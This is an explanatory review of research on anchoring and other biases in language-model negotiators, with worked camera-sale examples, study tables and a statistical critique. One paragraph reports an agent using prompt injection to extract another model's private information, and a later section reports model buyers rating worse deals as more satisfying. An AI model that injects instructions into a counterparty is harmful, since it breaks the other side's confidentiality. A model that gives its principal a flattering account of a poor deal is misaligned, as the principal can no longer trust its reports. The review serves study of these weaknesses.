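# Anchoring, framing and other cognitive biases in language-model negotiators

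## Bargaining terms and how language models negotiate

A language-model negotiator is a large language model (a program trained to continue text) instructed to bargain for a person or firm, called its principal. It exchanges messages and offers with a counterparty, which may be a person or another model. Researchers have studied such negotiators mostly in simulated sales, and they report errors that resemble those of human negotiators. Deals shift toward the first number proposed, choices change with the wording of an offer, models accept different terms under time pressure, and some models reveal limits they were told to keep secret. Deciding which of these behaviors are actually mistakes requires a few ideas from bargaining theory, which a single sale can introduce.

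### One sale

A woman is selling a used camera. A dealer has offered her $400, so she will not sell it for less. A buyer could get the same camera from a shop for $600, so he will not pay more. These two figures are the parties' reservation values, the worst price each would still accept. The dealer's offer and the shop's price are their outside options, which they fall back on if the talks fail. Each also has a target price, the price they hope for, say $580 for her and $430 for him. A deal that misses a target can still be worth accepting. At $500, the buyer pays more than he hoped but $100 less than he would at the shop.

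The surplus is the $200 gap between the reservation values, and a deal divides it. At $520 the seller gets $120 more than her minimum, or 60% of the surplus, and the buyer keeps the other $80, or 40%. In general, with a seller's reservation value *s*, a buyer's *b* and a price *p*, the seller's share is (*p* − *s*)/(*b* − *s*) and the buyer's is (*b* − *p*)/(*b* − *s*). *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) instead measures the split in dollars, as the seller's gain minus the buyer's, which is $40 here and would be zero at $500. The dollar measure needs some care because a $40 advantage is a 60/40 split of a $200 surplus but a 90/10 split of a $50 surplus.

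If the two walk away without a deal, the talks have ended in an impasse, and both lose a possible gain. But if the buyer's maximum had been $350, no price would have suited both, and walking away would have been correct. Neither party can see the other's limit, so neither knows at the start which situation it is in.

| Seller's minimum | Buyer's maximum | Outcome | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Reading |
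|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $600 | Deal at $520 | $120 | $80 | Surplus split 60/40 |
| $400 | $600 | Deal at $620 | $220 | −$20 | Buyer's limit violated |
| $400 | $600 | No deal | $0 | $0 | Impasse |
| $400 | $350 | No deal | $0 | $0 | Correct outcome |
| $400 | $350 | Deal at $380 | −$20 | −$30 | Both limits violated |

### How an experiment runs

An experiment starts by giving each model private instructions, which determine what it can reasonably infer during the talks. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) gave each model its role, its reservation value, a formula for its payoff, a description of the item and a list of permitted actions. The prompt in *Who Should Know What?* (2026) also specifies that costs and values are independent random draws between 20 and 100, so a model cannot use its own reservation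 value to estimate the other side's.

In the simulation that Bergemann and colleagues built, the seller posts a listing price, the buyer replies, and they alternate for at most ten rounds. On each turn, a model first writes reasoning that the counterparty cannot see. It may then take up to three actions, such as sending a message, making a binding offer, answering one, looking up past market prices or quitting. Separating offers from messages lets researchers score a sale without having to decide whether a remark like "I saw one for $450" is a bid, a hint or a comment about the market.

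Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, accepted that problem for the sake of realism. They let buyer and seller talk freely for up to 30 rounds, and had another model, GPT-4o, extract the latest price and judge whether the buyer had accepted. Any misreading by GPT-4o therefore affects the results. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, both sides instead submit offers at the same time and trade at the midpoint once the bid reaches the ask. A bid of $540 against an ask of $500 would sell the camera for $520.

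The studies' prompts also differ. Bergemann and colleagues included expert advice in theirs, such as to open aggressively and to concede in shrinking steps, so a model that opens high is partly following instructions. Zhu and colleagues deliberately avoided tuning their prompts.

Studies usually report three scores. The deal rate is the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement, the share of surplus is calculated as above, and the violation rate is how often deals go beyond a party's limit. A high deal rate is good only when there is room for agreement, so Bergemann and colleagues mixed 400 sales that had such room with 200 that had none.

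Even in the first kind of sale, the deal rate is a poor measure of how well a model bargains. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, most of them recent. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9% of the feasible deals and captured 52% of the surplus, while Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3% and captured 69%. On the camera, that difference in surplus would be about $34. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, captured 19%, while a mechanical rule that gave up 1% of its remaining room with every offer captured 27%.

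Violations are now rare among the stronger models. Twelve of the 13 never struck a deal where none should exist. Violations were more common among the older models that Zhu and colleagues tested. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, went over the buyer's budget in 11.76% of cases. But a model can avoid violations and still serve its principal badly. Some buyers in that experiment had budgets 20% above the retail price. No model exceeded such a budget, but several sometimes paid more than the retail price, which hardly any principal would want.

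### What self-play can show

In self-play, copies of the same model take both sides. Since the two parties are equally skilled, an uneven split suggests that the roles or the rules favor one side. Bergemann and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 divided the surplus almost evenly against itself, with 48.5% going to the buyer and 51.5% to the seller. When OpenAI's o3 played itself, the buyer got 32.3% and the seller 67.7%. The seller, who names the first price in their set-up, therefore earned a much larger share in o3's self-play than in DeepSeek-V3's. Self-play also shows whether two copies of a model reach deals or stall.

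Self-play cannot rank models by the surplus they win, because a model that plays both buyer and seller always averages half. It also doesn't show how a model handles a negotiating style other than its own. In sales where no price would benefit both sides, o3 sellers never accepted a losing price from o3 buyers, but GPT-4.1 sellers facing the same buyers did so 11.5% of the time. *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (2024) had reported a similar pattern in earlier models, with Claude 2 excelling at reaching agreement with itself but ranking lower against other models. Self-play seems to have a related problem as a training method. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) reports minimal improvement in strictly competitive bargaining, where the models tended to overfit.

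Pairing different models removes some of these limits but doesn't show why a deal was bad, since a buyer may overpay because it negotiates poorly or because the seller negotiates well. Zhang and colleagues addressed this by making the counterparty a program. They know its reservation value, urgency and stance, and a language model only puts its moves into words. Every tested model faced the same 1,800 negotiations, so differences in the results come from the tested model. This setup is less realistic, because it only tests how well a model negotiates against one particular set of formulas.

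### Biases and exploits

A bias is a departure from what the principal's interests and the available information warrant, so a poor price alone is not evidence of one. Anyone who claims to have found a bias has to say what those interests and that information were. A principal who would rather be kind than get the last dollar is not harmed by a soft deal. A buyer who knows little about the camera may learn something true about it from a high opening offer, in which case some movement towards the offer is reasonable and only movement beyond that is anchoring.

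Zhang and colleagues ran negotiations in which the counterparty, a program, sent messages that reflected its real stance, and others in which the wording was muted. The wording never changed the prices that the program offered or accepted. A negotiator could have ignored it, so this true information should not have reduced the negotiator's surplus. Yet all 13 models captured less surplus on average when the informative wording was present, by between 0.9 and 6.3 percentage points. The estimate was clearly distinguishable from zero for nine of them. The researchers' interpretation is that warm messages led to excessive concessions and pressing ones to brittle play.

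An exploit is a move by which a counterparty gains from a predictable weakness. Say the camera buyer's negotiator always agrees to split the difference between the two offers. If the buyer has bid $440 and a seller unaware of this habit asks $600, they settle at $520. A seller who has noticed the habit can exploit it by asking $700, which raises the price to $570. Tests against ordinary opponents can therefore understate how much a bias would cost against an opponent that is looking for it.

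Some exploits target weaknesses other than biased judgement. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. 凤凰网科技's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, describes one in which an agent tried to extract private information by prompt injection, planting instructions for the other model inside a message. If the attempt had succeeded, the other model would have leaked the information however well it judged prices.

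### One model, many principals

Human negotiators also make errors, but these vary from person to person and mostly cancel out over many deals. If 10,000 people each negotiated one deal and were off by about $20 in a random direction, their combined error would typically be about $2,000 (20 times the square root of 10,000). If one model negotiated for the same 10,000 principals and gave away $5 on each deal, they would lose $50,000 in total. These numbers are invented, but in general the total from a shared error grows in proportion to the number of deals, while the total from independent errors grows only with its square root.

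A shared error is also more worth finding than one person's error, which a dealer can exploit only with that person. A firm can rehearse against a publicly available model as often as it likes, then use what it learns on everyone the model represents. This presupposes that a model's habits are stable, and there is some evidence that they are. Zhang and colleagues sorted their models into five bargaining styles, and no model changed style when the counterparty's behaviour changed.

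Zhu and colleagues estimated how much money a buyer or seller loses by using a weaker model than the other side. Against DeepSeek-R1, weaker buyer models paid roughly 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 itself paid, and weaker seller models received 7% to 14% less than it did. The estimates are based on 39 negotiations that every pairing completed. The average payment was above $1.2 million, so houses presumably dominate the estimates, and the percentages can't be assumed to hold for cheap goods. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) raises the wider concern that quirks which look harmless in a single agent might compound when many agents interact.

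### Project Deal

People have already delegated real trades to language models. For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a budget of $100. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they would sell or buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their negotiator to behave. The answers became the negotiator's private instructions. The negotiators then posted listings and haggled on the office's messaging system without going back to the employees for approval. In the market whose deals were honored, they made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The employees then met and exchanged the goods.

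The bargaining had no fixed protocol. In one exchange, a seller's negotiator suggested about $75 for an old folding bicycle. The buyer's negotiator, which had already advertised that it could spend up to $100, offered $55, and they split the difference at $65.

Anthropic ran three more copies of the market. In two of the four markets, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Participants with Opus completed an average of 2.07 more deals than those with Haiku. With the item held constant, an Opus seller obtained $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference is roughly an eighth of the mean price, which was about $20. Haiku sold a broken bicycle for $38, and Opus sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65.

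The participants did not seem to notice a difference between the two models' deals. On a seven-point scale from unfair to one party to unfair to the other, deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. Chance alone could easily produce such a split (p = 0.345).

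The survey did not detect participants noticing the difference, but a ranking from only 28 people cannot show that they missed it. Averages near the middle of a two-ended scale can also hide deals that were unfair in opposite directions.

The gap between the models is real, but it does not show that any particular bias caused it, because Opus and Haiku differ in many ways. Opus asked $60 for a laboratory-grown ruby and several interested parties bid it up to $65, while Haiku asked $40 for the same stone and came down to $35. The difference could reflect a better sense of the market, a bolder opening, firmer resistance to a low bid, or luck in who turned up. Anthropic cautions that the completed trades were not random, so the price estimates may overstate Opus's advantage if it was better at finding promising partners. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect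 on prices once the researchers allowed for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, had employees in six offices trade books through Claude agents. The choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did, but the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their principals. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent that does not know what its principal likes can make a bad trade even if it bargains without bias. An experimenter could attribute part of a price gap to anchoring only by changing the opening offer while keeping the model, the item and both sides' limits fixed.

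## Experiments on extreme opening offers

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in human judgement. People who see a number before they make an estimate tend to give an estimate too close to it. One explanation is insufficient adjustment, in which people adjust away from the number but stop at the first value that seems plausible. Another is selective accessibility. Someone who sees a townhouse listed at $750,000 notices features that might justify the price, such as the spacious backyard and the oak floors, and these features then come to mind when they make an offer.

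In 2001, Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler found that negotiators who made the first offer got better results. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, published by Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues in 2025, combined 374 effects from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. People who made the first offer did better than people who moved second, by 0.42 standard deviations. Ambitious first offers did better than moderate ones, by 1.14 standard deviations. The size of the first offer also correlated with the value of the final agreement (*r* = 0.62).

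The published studies probably exaggerate these gains. Petrowsky and colleagues ran 21 checks for publication bias on the results about agreement value, and 14 suggested bias. After correction, the correlation between opening and agreement remained significantly positive, but the other two advantages did not. Of the 374 effects, 366 came from laboratory experiments, classroom exercises or written scenarios, with little at stake.

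Ambitious openings also led to more impasses, by 0.42 standard deviations, and left recipients less satisfied, by 0.40. The impasse estimate comes from only seven studies, but neither result showed much sign of publication bias. Petrowsky and colleagues then ran two experiments with 2,121 participants. In one, participants could spend up to $25 million on a pharmaceutical plant, and the seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. Across the two experiments, selective accessibility explained why higher openings drew higher counteroffers, and anger explained why buyers expected the talks to fail and thought worse of the seller.

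Moving first carries other risks. A seller who underestimates what the buyer would pay can open too low and reduce the final price. In negotiations over several issues, an opening offer can also reveal the negotiator's priorities, which the other side can use. The correlation between opening offer and agreement was accordingly weaker in studies where the parties had some compatible interests or could trade one issue for another (*r* = 0.42) than in studies of pure haggling (*r* = 0.67).

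### Final prices track first prices

In an early experiment on language models, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 bargain over an object in 100 games, using an invented currency. They ran the games on NegotiationArena, a test platform they introduced in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* The seller's cost was a random number between 20 and 40, the buyer's maximum was between 60 and 80, and the seller always opened. The rank correlation between the opening and final prices was 0.716, where 1 would mean that the games rank in the same order by either price and 0 would mean no such relation. This correlation alone does not prove a bias, since an opening price may also carry information.

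Part of the pattern seems to come from splitting the difference. GPT-4's proposals closely followed the average of the previous two. If both sides followed this rule exactly, with the seller opening at *p*₁ and the buyer replying with *p*₂, the next offer would be (*p*₁ + *p*₂)/2, the one after that would be the average of *p*₂ and this new offer, and so on. The offers would converge on (*p*₁ + 2*p*₂)/3. If the camera's seller asked $600 and the buyer bid $440, as before, but they kept averaging instead of meeting halfway at once, they would settle at about $493. If the seller asked $700 and the buyer still bid $440, they would settle at about $527. A third of any increase in the opening offer is therefore added to the final price if the buyer's first reply stays the same, and more if the reply rises too.

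The habit can also produce offers that make no sense. Bianchi and colleagues raised the buyer's maximum to about ten times the seller's cost. A buyer who would pay 400 for something offered at 50 should either accept or ask for less. In 41% of these games, GPT-4 replied with a higher price than the seller had asked, compared with 11% when the buyer's maximum was ordinary. Telling it to be self-interested made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 treats meeting in the middle as necessary for a successful negotiation. The midpoint between the asking price and the buyer's maximum would be far above the asking price in these games.

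In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) repeated the 100-game experiment with newer models. The rank correlation was about 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, each playing against itself. They also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. Increasing it from 0 to 1 raised the correlation from 0.71 to 0.90 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 0.90 to 0.92 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The opening remained a good predictor of the price at every temperature they tried.

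The two teams measured prices differently, so these figures do not show that the effect has grown since GPT-4. Bianchi and colleagues used the actual prices. Ríos and colleagues rescaled each price so that the seller's cost was 0 and the buyer's maximum was 1, which can by itself create a correlation between asking and final prices. For example, a seller might always ask 50 and get 48 from a buyer who would pay up to 70. If the seller's cost is 20, the rescaled prices are 0.60 and 0.56. If the cost is 40, both rescaled prices fall, to 0.33 and 0.27, even though the actual prices are the same.

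Opening offers also seem to matter when price is only one of many terms. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated car sales with ten terms, including price, delivery date, trade-in value, color and warranty. Each side had private weights for how much it valued each term. Final prices should depend on these weights, since a buyer who cares little about price could accept a higher one in exchange for a better warranty. But in 123 sedan sales, the final price was only weakly related to either side's weight on price and strongly related to the first price proposed.

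Sellers also did not use the price to make up for concessions on other terms. When a seller gave up its preferred model or interior finish, the final price was within $1,000, on average, of the price in sales where the buyer conceded instead. This fits the researchers' view that the price was mostly set by small adjustments from the first number.

Cosentino and colleagues present the relation in the car sales as a scatter plot without a correlation coefficient, so readers cannot check whether it is weaker than in simple haggling, as it is for people. The prompts may also have contributed to the relation. Cosentino and colleagues urged both sides to reach agreement, and their example of how to format an offer used a price of $35,000, exactly the midpoint of the prices that both sides were allowed to accept. The models may have anchored on that price before either side made an offer.

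### Changing the opening price

A cleaner test changes only the opening offer. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test for a camera, as part of a benchmark called AgoraBench. The seller opened at $550 in one version and $520 in another, and the buyer made the first offer in a third. The average prices were as follows.

| Buyer | Seller starts at $550 | Seller starts at $520 | Buyer makes the first offer |
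|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

Starting $30 lower reduced the average price by $12.50, $14.80 and $5.40, or between 18% and 49% of the change in the opening offer. This range includes the 33% that an exact split-the-difference rule would give, so the results are at least consistent with these models mostly meeting somewhere in the middle.

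Making the first offer helped two of the buyers, but Gemini 1.5 Flash paid the most when it went first. A buyer can lose by opening too high, though Oh and colleagues do not establish that this happened here. Buyers also sometimes undermined their own offers. In one negotiation, GPT-4o-mini changed its offers in a way that would give a seller little reason to treat any of them as firm, going from $480 down to $475 and then $450, and later returning to $480.

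The test covers only one product and three Gemini models that are now old, and the averages come without any measure of uncertainty. The $5.40 difference in particular could easily be noise.

### Telling the seller to anchor

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, ran a much larger experiment. They took 161 items from a dataset of online bargaining based on Craigslist, a classified-advertising site. Each item came with a description, a target price for the seller and a lower target price for the buyer. Two models then negotiated for up to 20 turns. The researchers ran every item twice under each of three conditions, which gave 322 negotiations per condition:

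- In the baseline, neither side received any instructions about anchoring.
- In the anchoring condition, the prompt told the seller to begin with an offer above its target price, without saying how far above.
- In the warned condition, the seller received the same instruction and the prompt told the buyer about it.

They scored each deal by the buyer's utility. A price *p* gives the buyer a utility of (*m* − *p*)/(*m* − *t*), where *t* is the buyer's target price and *m* is its maximum. The buyer scores 1 if it pays its target price, 0 if it pays its maximum, and less than 0 if it pays more than that. The seller's utility works the same way in reverse.

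Takenami and colleagues set the buyer's maximum 70% of the way from the buyer's target up to the seller's target. They used it only for scoring and did not give it to the models, so a negative score does not mean that a buyer disobeyed its principal.

In one apartment sale, the seller's target price was $2,550 and the buyer's was $1,530, which puts the buyer's maximum at $2,244. In the baseline, the seller opened at $2,550 and they settled at $2,150, which gave the buyer a utility of 0.13. When the seller was instructed to anchor, it opened at $2,750 and they settled at $2,450, which gave the buyer a utility of −0.29.

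The same thing happened on average with all four models that played against themselves. In the last two rows of the table, the sellers faced models trained to reason at length before they answer. GPT-4o faced o1, and Qwen2.5 faced QwQ.

| Buyer | Baseline | Seller anchors | Seller anchors, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.41 | −0.35 |
| GPT-4 | 0.20 | −0.34 | −0.21 |
| Llama 3 | 0.42 | −0.21 | −0.02 |
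| Qwen2.5 | 0.02 | −0.39 | −0.19 |
| o1 | 0.21 | −0.19 | 0.01 |
| QwQ | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

For GPT-4o, the fall from −0.04 to −0.41 means the average price moved from 73% to 99% of the way up from the buyer's target to the seller's. Llama 3 had the best baseline of the four models and the largest drop, 0.63.

Individual results varied widely, partly because a one-dollar change in price affects the score more for some items than for others. It changes the buyer's utility by 0.71 on a stool with targets of $13 and $15, but by about 0.001 on the apartment. However, the researchers compared the same items across conditions, and the differences between all three conditions were statistically significant for each of the four models in self-play.

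The opening number may not have caused the whole difference, because a seller told to anchor may also bargain harder for the rest of the conversation. In the apartment example, the opening rose by $200 but the final price rose by $300, which is hard to explain by the first number alone. One example is not conclusive, but the experiment measures the effect of an instruction to anchor, whereas Oh and colleagues measured the effect of a different starting price.

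Each negotiator also had a randomly assigned personality, described by adjectives for five standard traits such as agreeableness and extraversion. None of the traits was significantly related to how much a buyer lost when the seller anchored. This suggests that a principal can't protect itself just by asking for a less agreeable negotiator, although this may not hold for more specific instructions.

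The versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1 in this experiment date from April, August and December 2024, so later models may lose different amounts. Ríos and colleagues tested models from 2025, but they did not vary the sellers' instructions or warn the buyers, so their results do not update the figures in the table.

### Warnings and reasoning

Warning the models about the tactic did not bring any of them back to its baseline price. The warning recovered about a sixth of what GPT-4o had lost to the anchoring seller, about a quarter of the loss for GPT-4, 30% for Llama 3 and half for Qwen2.5.

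Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring, but their results for o1 only partly support this. Without a warning, o1 lost 0.40 in utility against the anchoring seller and GPT-4o lost 0.38, so o1 was no more resistant. With a warning, o1 lost 0.20 and GPT-4o lost 0.32. In another apartment negotiation, both buyers had been warned and faced the same $2,850 opening offer. GPT-4o settled at $2,400, while o1 kept pushing toward its target and settled at $1,950.

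QwQ gives the stronger evidence that reasoning helps, because its developers built it from Qwen2.5, which makes the two models easier to compare. Without a warning, QwQ lost 0.26 and Qwen2.5 lost 0.41; with a warning, QwQ lost nothing. Both differences were statistically significant.

A principal choosing a negotiator would care about the price as well as the size of the drop, and o1 got better prices than GPT-4o in every condition. Even without a warning, it scored −0.19 against an anchoring seller, while GPT-4o scored −0.41. Instructing the seller to anchor lowered both models' scores by about the same amount, so o1's advantage came from its better baseline.

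The experiment also doesn't show how the warning affected the buyers. It may have helped them discount an inflated number, or it may have just made them more suspicious and stubborn, which would have lowered the price against any seller. A fourth condition, with a warned buyer and a seller that had no instruction to anchor, could have distinguished these explanations. It would also have shown whether warned buyers lose good deals by distrusting reasonable offers.

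### Buyers who report being satisfied

After each negotiation, Takenami and colleagues gave both models a 16-question survey that psychologists use to measure people's satisfaction with a negotiation. The questions cover the outcome, the process, the relationship with the other side and the negotiator's feelings about itself, and each is answered on a scale from 1 to 7.

GPT-4o buyers paid much more when the seller anchored, but their average scores rose slightly on all four parts of the survey. Their rating of the process, for example, increased from 5.30 to 5.42. Llama 3 buyers also gave higher ratings after worse deals, while ratings from GPT-4 and Qwen2.5 buyers hardly changed. The researchers read 50 pairs of GPT-4o negotiations in which the anchoring seller had obtained a higher price. In 32 pairs, the buyer reported more satisfaction with the more expensive deal.

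The proposed explanation is that the buyer sees a discount from a high opening as a success. This is plausible, but it does not fit the apartment case well, where the buyer got $400 off the ordinary opening and only $300 off the inflated one, yet rated the process and the relationship higher after the inflated opening. A polite seller or a smooth conversation might explain the ratings just as well.

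Petrowsky and colleagues found that people, by contrast, are less satisfied when they receive ambitious offers, and that some become angry enough that the talks fail. A seller facing human buyers therefore has a reason to open more moderately. If model buyers neither object to an extreme opening nor leave, a seller can open more aggressively at little risk. The survey suggests that they may not object, but the utility scores don't show whether they leave, because a negotiation without a deal has no price to score.

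The ratings are only text that a model produces when asked, so they are weak evidence about anything like feelings. They matter in practice because a principal might ask its negotiator how a purchase went. On this evidence, GPT-4o could have given a favorable report after paying close to the seller's target price.

### Openings at round numbers

Ríos and colleagues found that sellers in their 100 games favored round numbers for their opening prices. Both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often asked for 50 or another multiple of 5, across a wide range of costs. The researchers call this semantic anchoring, meaning that the models choose familiar numbers instead of working out a price from their costs.

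An opening of 50 was too low in all of these games, because the buyer's maximum was always at least 60. The seller could not see that maximum, so it could not be sure its offer was too low. But a buyer will hardly ever pay more than the seller asks, so a seller who opened at 50 gave up at least 10 units with its first offer. Setting the anchor harmed the seller here, which is the risk of moving first that Petrowsky and colleagues describe for people.

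Ríos and colleagues varied the gap between the seller's cost and the buyer's maximum from 10 to 90, with 20 games at each step. The seller got the larger share when the gap was small, but the buyer did once the gap passed about 50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 65 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers attribute this to each model having its own estimate of the object's value. The pattern may also arise because the seller asks for roughly the same price in every game, which would let the buyer keep any increase in its maximum.

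GPT-4 was also sensitive to the scale of the amounts. When Bianchi and colleagues multiplied every amount in the game by the same constant, which leaves the bargaining problem unchanged, the object sold for a smaller fraction of the buyer's money.

Round opening offers are easy to predict, so a buyer who knows the habit can prepare for it. They also give the buyer less information about the seller's cost. If sellers with costs of 22 and 38 both ask for 50, the buyer can infer very little from the asking price and has little reason to let it influence their offer.

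## Whether an opening offer biases the model or informs it

Anchoring would make final prices follow opening prices, but so would sensible bargaining. An asking price usually depends on things the seller knows and the buyer does not, such as the lowest price the seller would take, so a buyer who ignored the asking price would lose information.

### What a buyer can learn from an asking price

Suppose the camera's buyer, who would pay at most $600, knows that half of all sellers would take $400 and the other half need at least $500. He also knows how 100 such sellers open:

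| Seller's minimum | Opens at $520 | Opens at $600 |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | 30 sellers | 20 sellers |
| $500 | 10 sellers | 40 sellers |

If a seller asks $600, the chance that she needs $500 rises from 1/2 to 2/3, because 40 of the 60 sellers who open at $600 need $500. If she asks $520, the chance falls to 1/4. Both results follow from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

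If the buyer can make only one counteroffer and sellers accept any price that meets their minimum, offering $500 gains him $100 for certain. Offering $400 gains him $200, but only if the seller's minimum is $400. After the $600 opening, the $400 offer is worth $67 on average, so he should offer $500. After the $520 opening, it is worth $150, so he should offer $400. The $80 higher opening raises his offer by $100 without any mistake on his part. If he had offered $530 after the $600 opening, only the $30 above $500 would count as anchoring.

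The buyer's best response also depends on how sellers expect buyers to respond. If the sellers with a $400 minimum noticed how buyers respond, they might all start at $600. Then 50 of the 90 sellers who opened there would take $400, so the low offer would be worth $111 on average and the buyer should go back to offering $400. A buyer who kept offering $500 could be exploited. Ríos and colleagues found some model sellers that already behave in this uninformative way, asking for 50 across a wide range of costs.

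### Openings in supply contracts

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied a negotiation in which the buyer's opening offer reveals information about demand that the seller lacks. The seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and the buyer resells it to consumers for $60. They negotiate a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, and the seller considers the two equally likely. Together they gain $30 on each unit consumers buy and lose $30 on each unsold unit. Their joint profit is therefore highest when the last unit ordered has an even chance of selling, which means ordering 80 units if demand is high and 40 if it is low.

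The experiment comprised 9,840 negotiations by nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, ranging from the older GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. The figures on opening offers come from 2,160 of these negotiations, in which each model bargained against itself. The buyer made the first offer in half of them and the seller in the other half. The two sides alternated offers for up to ten rounds, with payoffs that shrank after every round.

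Liang and Xu compared the models with a computed equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given the other's strategy and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. In this equilibrium, a buyer who moves first proposes a contract that the seller accepts at once. If the seller moves first, a high-demand buyer accepts immediately and a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer, which the seller accepts. The models took 2.98 rounds on average to reach agreement, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium.

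The table shows how strongly the opening terms correlated with the final ones, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none.

| Who opens | Buyer's demand | Quantity | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Both kinds together | 0.911 | 0.862 |
| Buyer | High | 0.349 | 0.687 |
| Buyer | Low | 0.310 | 0.628 |
| Seller | Both kinds together | 0.164 | 0.381 |
| Seller | High | 0.435 | 0.725 |
| Seller | Low | 0.269 | 0.478 |

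When buyers opened, the 0.911 correlation between opening and final quantities mostly reflected demand. High-demand buyers first asked for 77.8 units on average and low-demand buyers for 41.6, and the final contracts stayed near the efficient quantities of 80 and 40. Pooling the two groups produces a high correlation even if the openings have no influence. Within the groups, the correlations were only 0.349 and 0.310.

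A rough calculation, which Liang and Xu do not make, shows how much the grouping contributes. Suppose the difference between high and low demand accounts for the same share *B* of the variance in both opening and final quantities. The combined correlation is then *B* + (1 − *B*)*r*, where *r* is the correlation within each group. If *r* is about 0.33, a combined correlation of 0.911 implies that *B* is about 0.87. The combined correlation would be about 0.87 even if openings had no relation to final quantities within either group.

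Even a perfect correlation between opening offers and final contracts would not prove bias, because in the computed equilibrium the seller accepts the buyer's first offer and the two are identical. A model that moves away from its opening therefore departs from the rational benchmark rather than resisting an anchor.

Payments are better evidence of anchoring because their correlation with the opening stayed high within each group. Demand cannot explain this, but differences between models or settings might, because each correlation combines nine models and four settings for how much each side lost from delay. In self-play, GPT-5.2 buyers got 37.9% of the surplus and Qwen3-Max buyers got 91.4%. If the models whose buyers do well also open with lower payments, opening and final payments will correlate across models even if no seller responds to the opening itself. The payment is also a total,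 so it partly reflects the size of the order.

Pairing different models does not remove this problem. Gemini 3 Pro claimed between 82% and 92% of the surplus with its first offers to GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max, and as a buyer it finished with 66.7%. In the setting where delay hurt the seller most, it also made much smaller concessions than Qwen3-Max did, so its good results may come from its opening offers, its small concessions or both.

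The negotiations that sellers opened are a better test of anchoring, because the buyer already knows the production cost and its own demand, so the seller has no private information to reveal. Sellers opened at 60.5 units on average, close to the midpoint between the two efficient quantities. Here, combining the two groups of buyers understates the relation instead of exaggerating it. The correlation is 0.435 and 0.269 within the groups but 0.164 when they are combined, because similar openings lead to about 80 units with one kind of buyer and about 40 with the other.

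Liang and Xu conclude that sellers' openings are weaker anchors than buyers' openings. The correlations of quantity and payment with the opening support this for all buyers combined and for low-demand buyers. For high-demand buyers, however, both correlations were stronger when the seller made the opening.

Making the first offer also brought little overall advantage. Buyers got 54.1% of the surplus when they opened and 52.8% when the seller did. The gap should have been larger if both sides opened ambitiously and first offers strongly influenced the outcome.

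Cosentino and colleagues ran car sales in which final prices followed the first price proposed, and their results give a different reason to suspect anchoring. Negotiators who received information about the other side's preferences understood it accurately and early in their reasoning, but did not reliably get better deals. A negotiator who already knows the other side's preferences has less to learn from its first offer, although the offer could still reveal something about the other side's limit.

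### A correlation created by rescaling

Using actual prices creates a similar problem in ordinary sales, because a seller with a higher cost tends to ask for a higher price and also to need one. Rescaling the prices, as Ríos and colleagues did, can itself create a correlation. Giving a third cost to the invented seller who always asks 50 and gets 48 from a buyer who would pay up to 70 shows how strong that correlation can be.

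| Seller's cost | Rescaled opening | Rescaled final price |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

The opening price was the same in every sale, so it cannot explain any difference between them. Yet the two columns fall together, with a rank correlation of 1, because rescaling turns each price into the seller's share of the surplus at that price. A higher cost lowers this share for both the opening and the final price, as long as the price is below the buyer's maximum.

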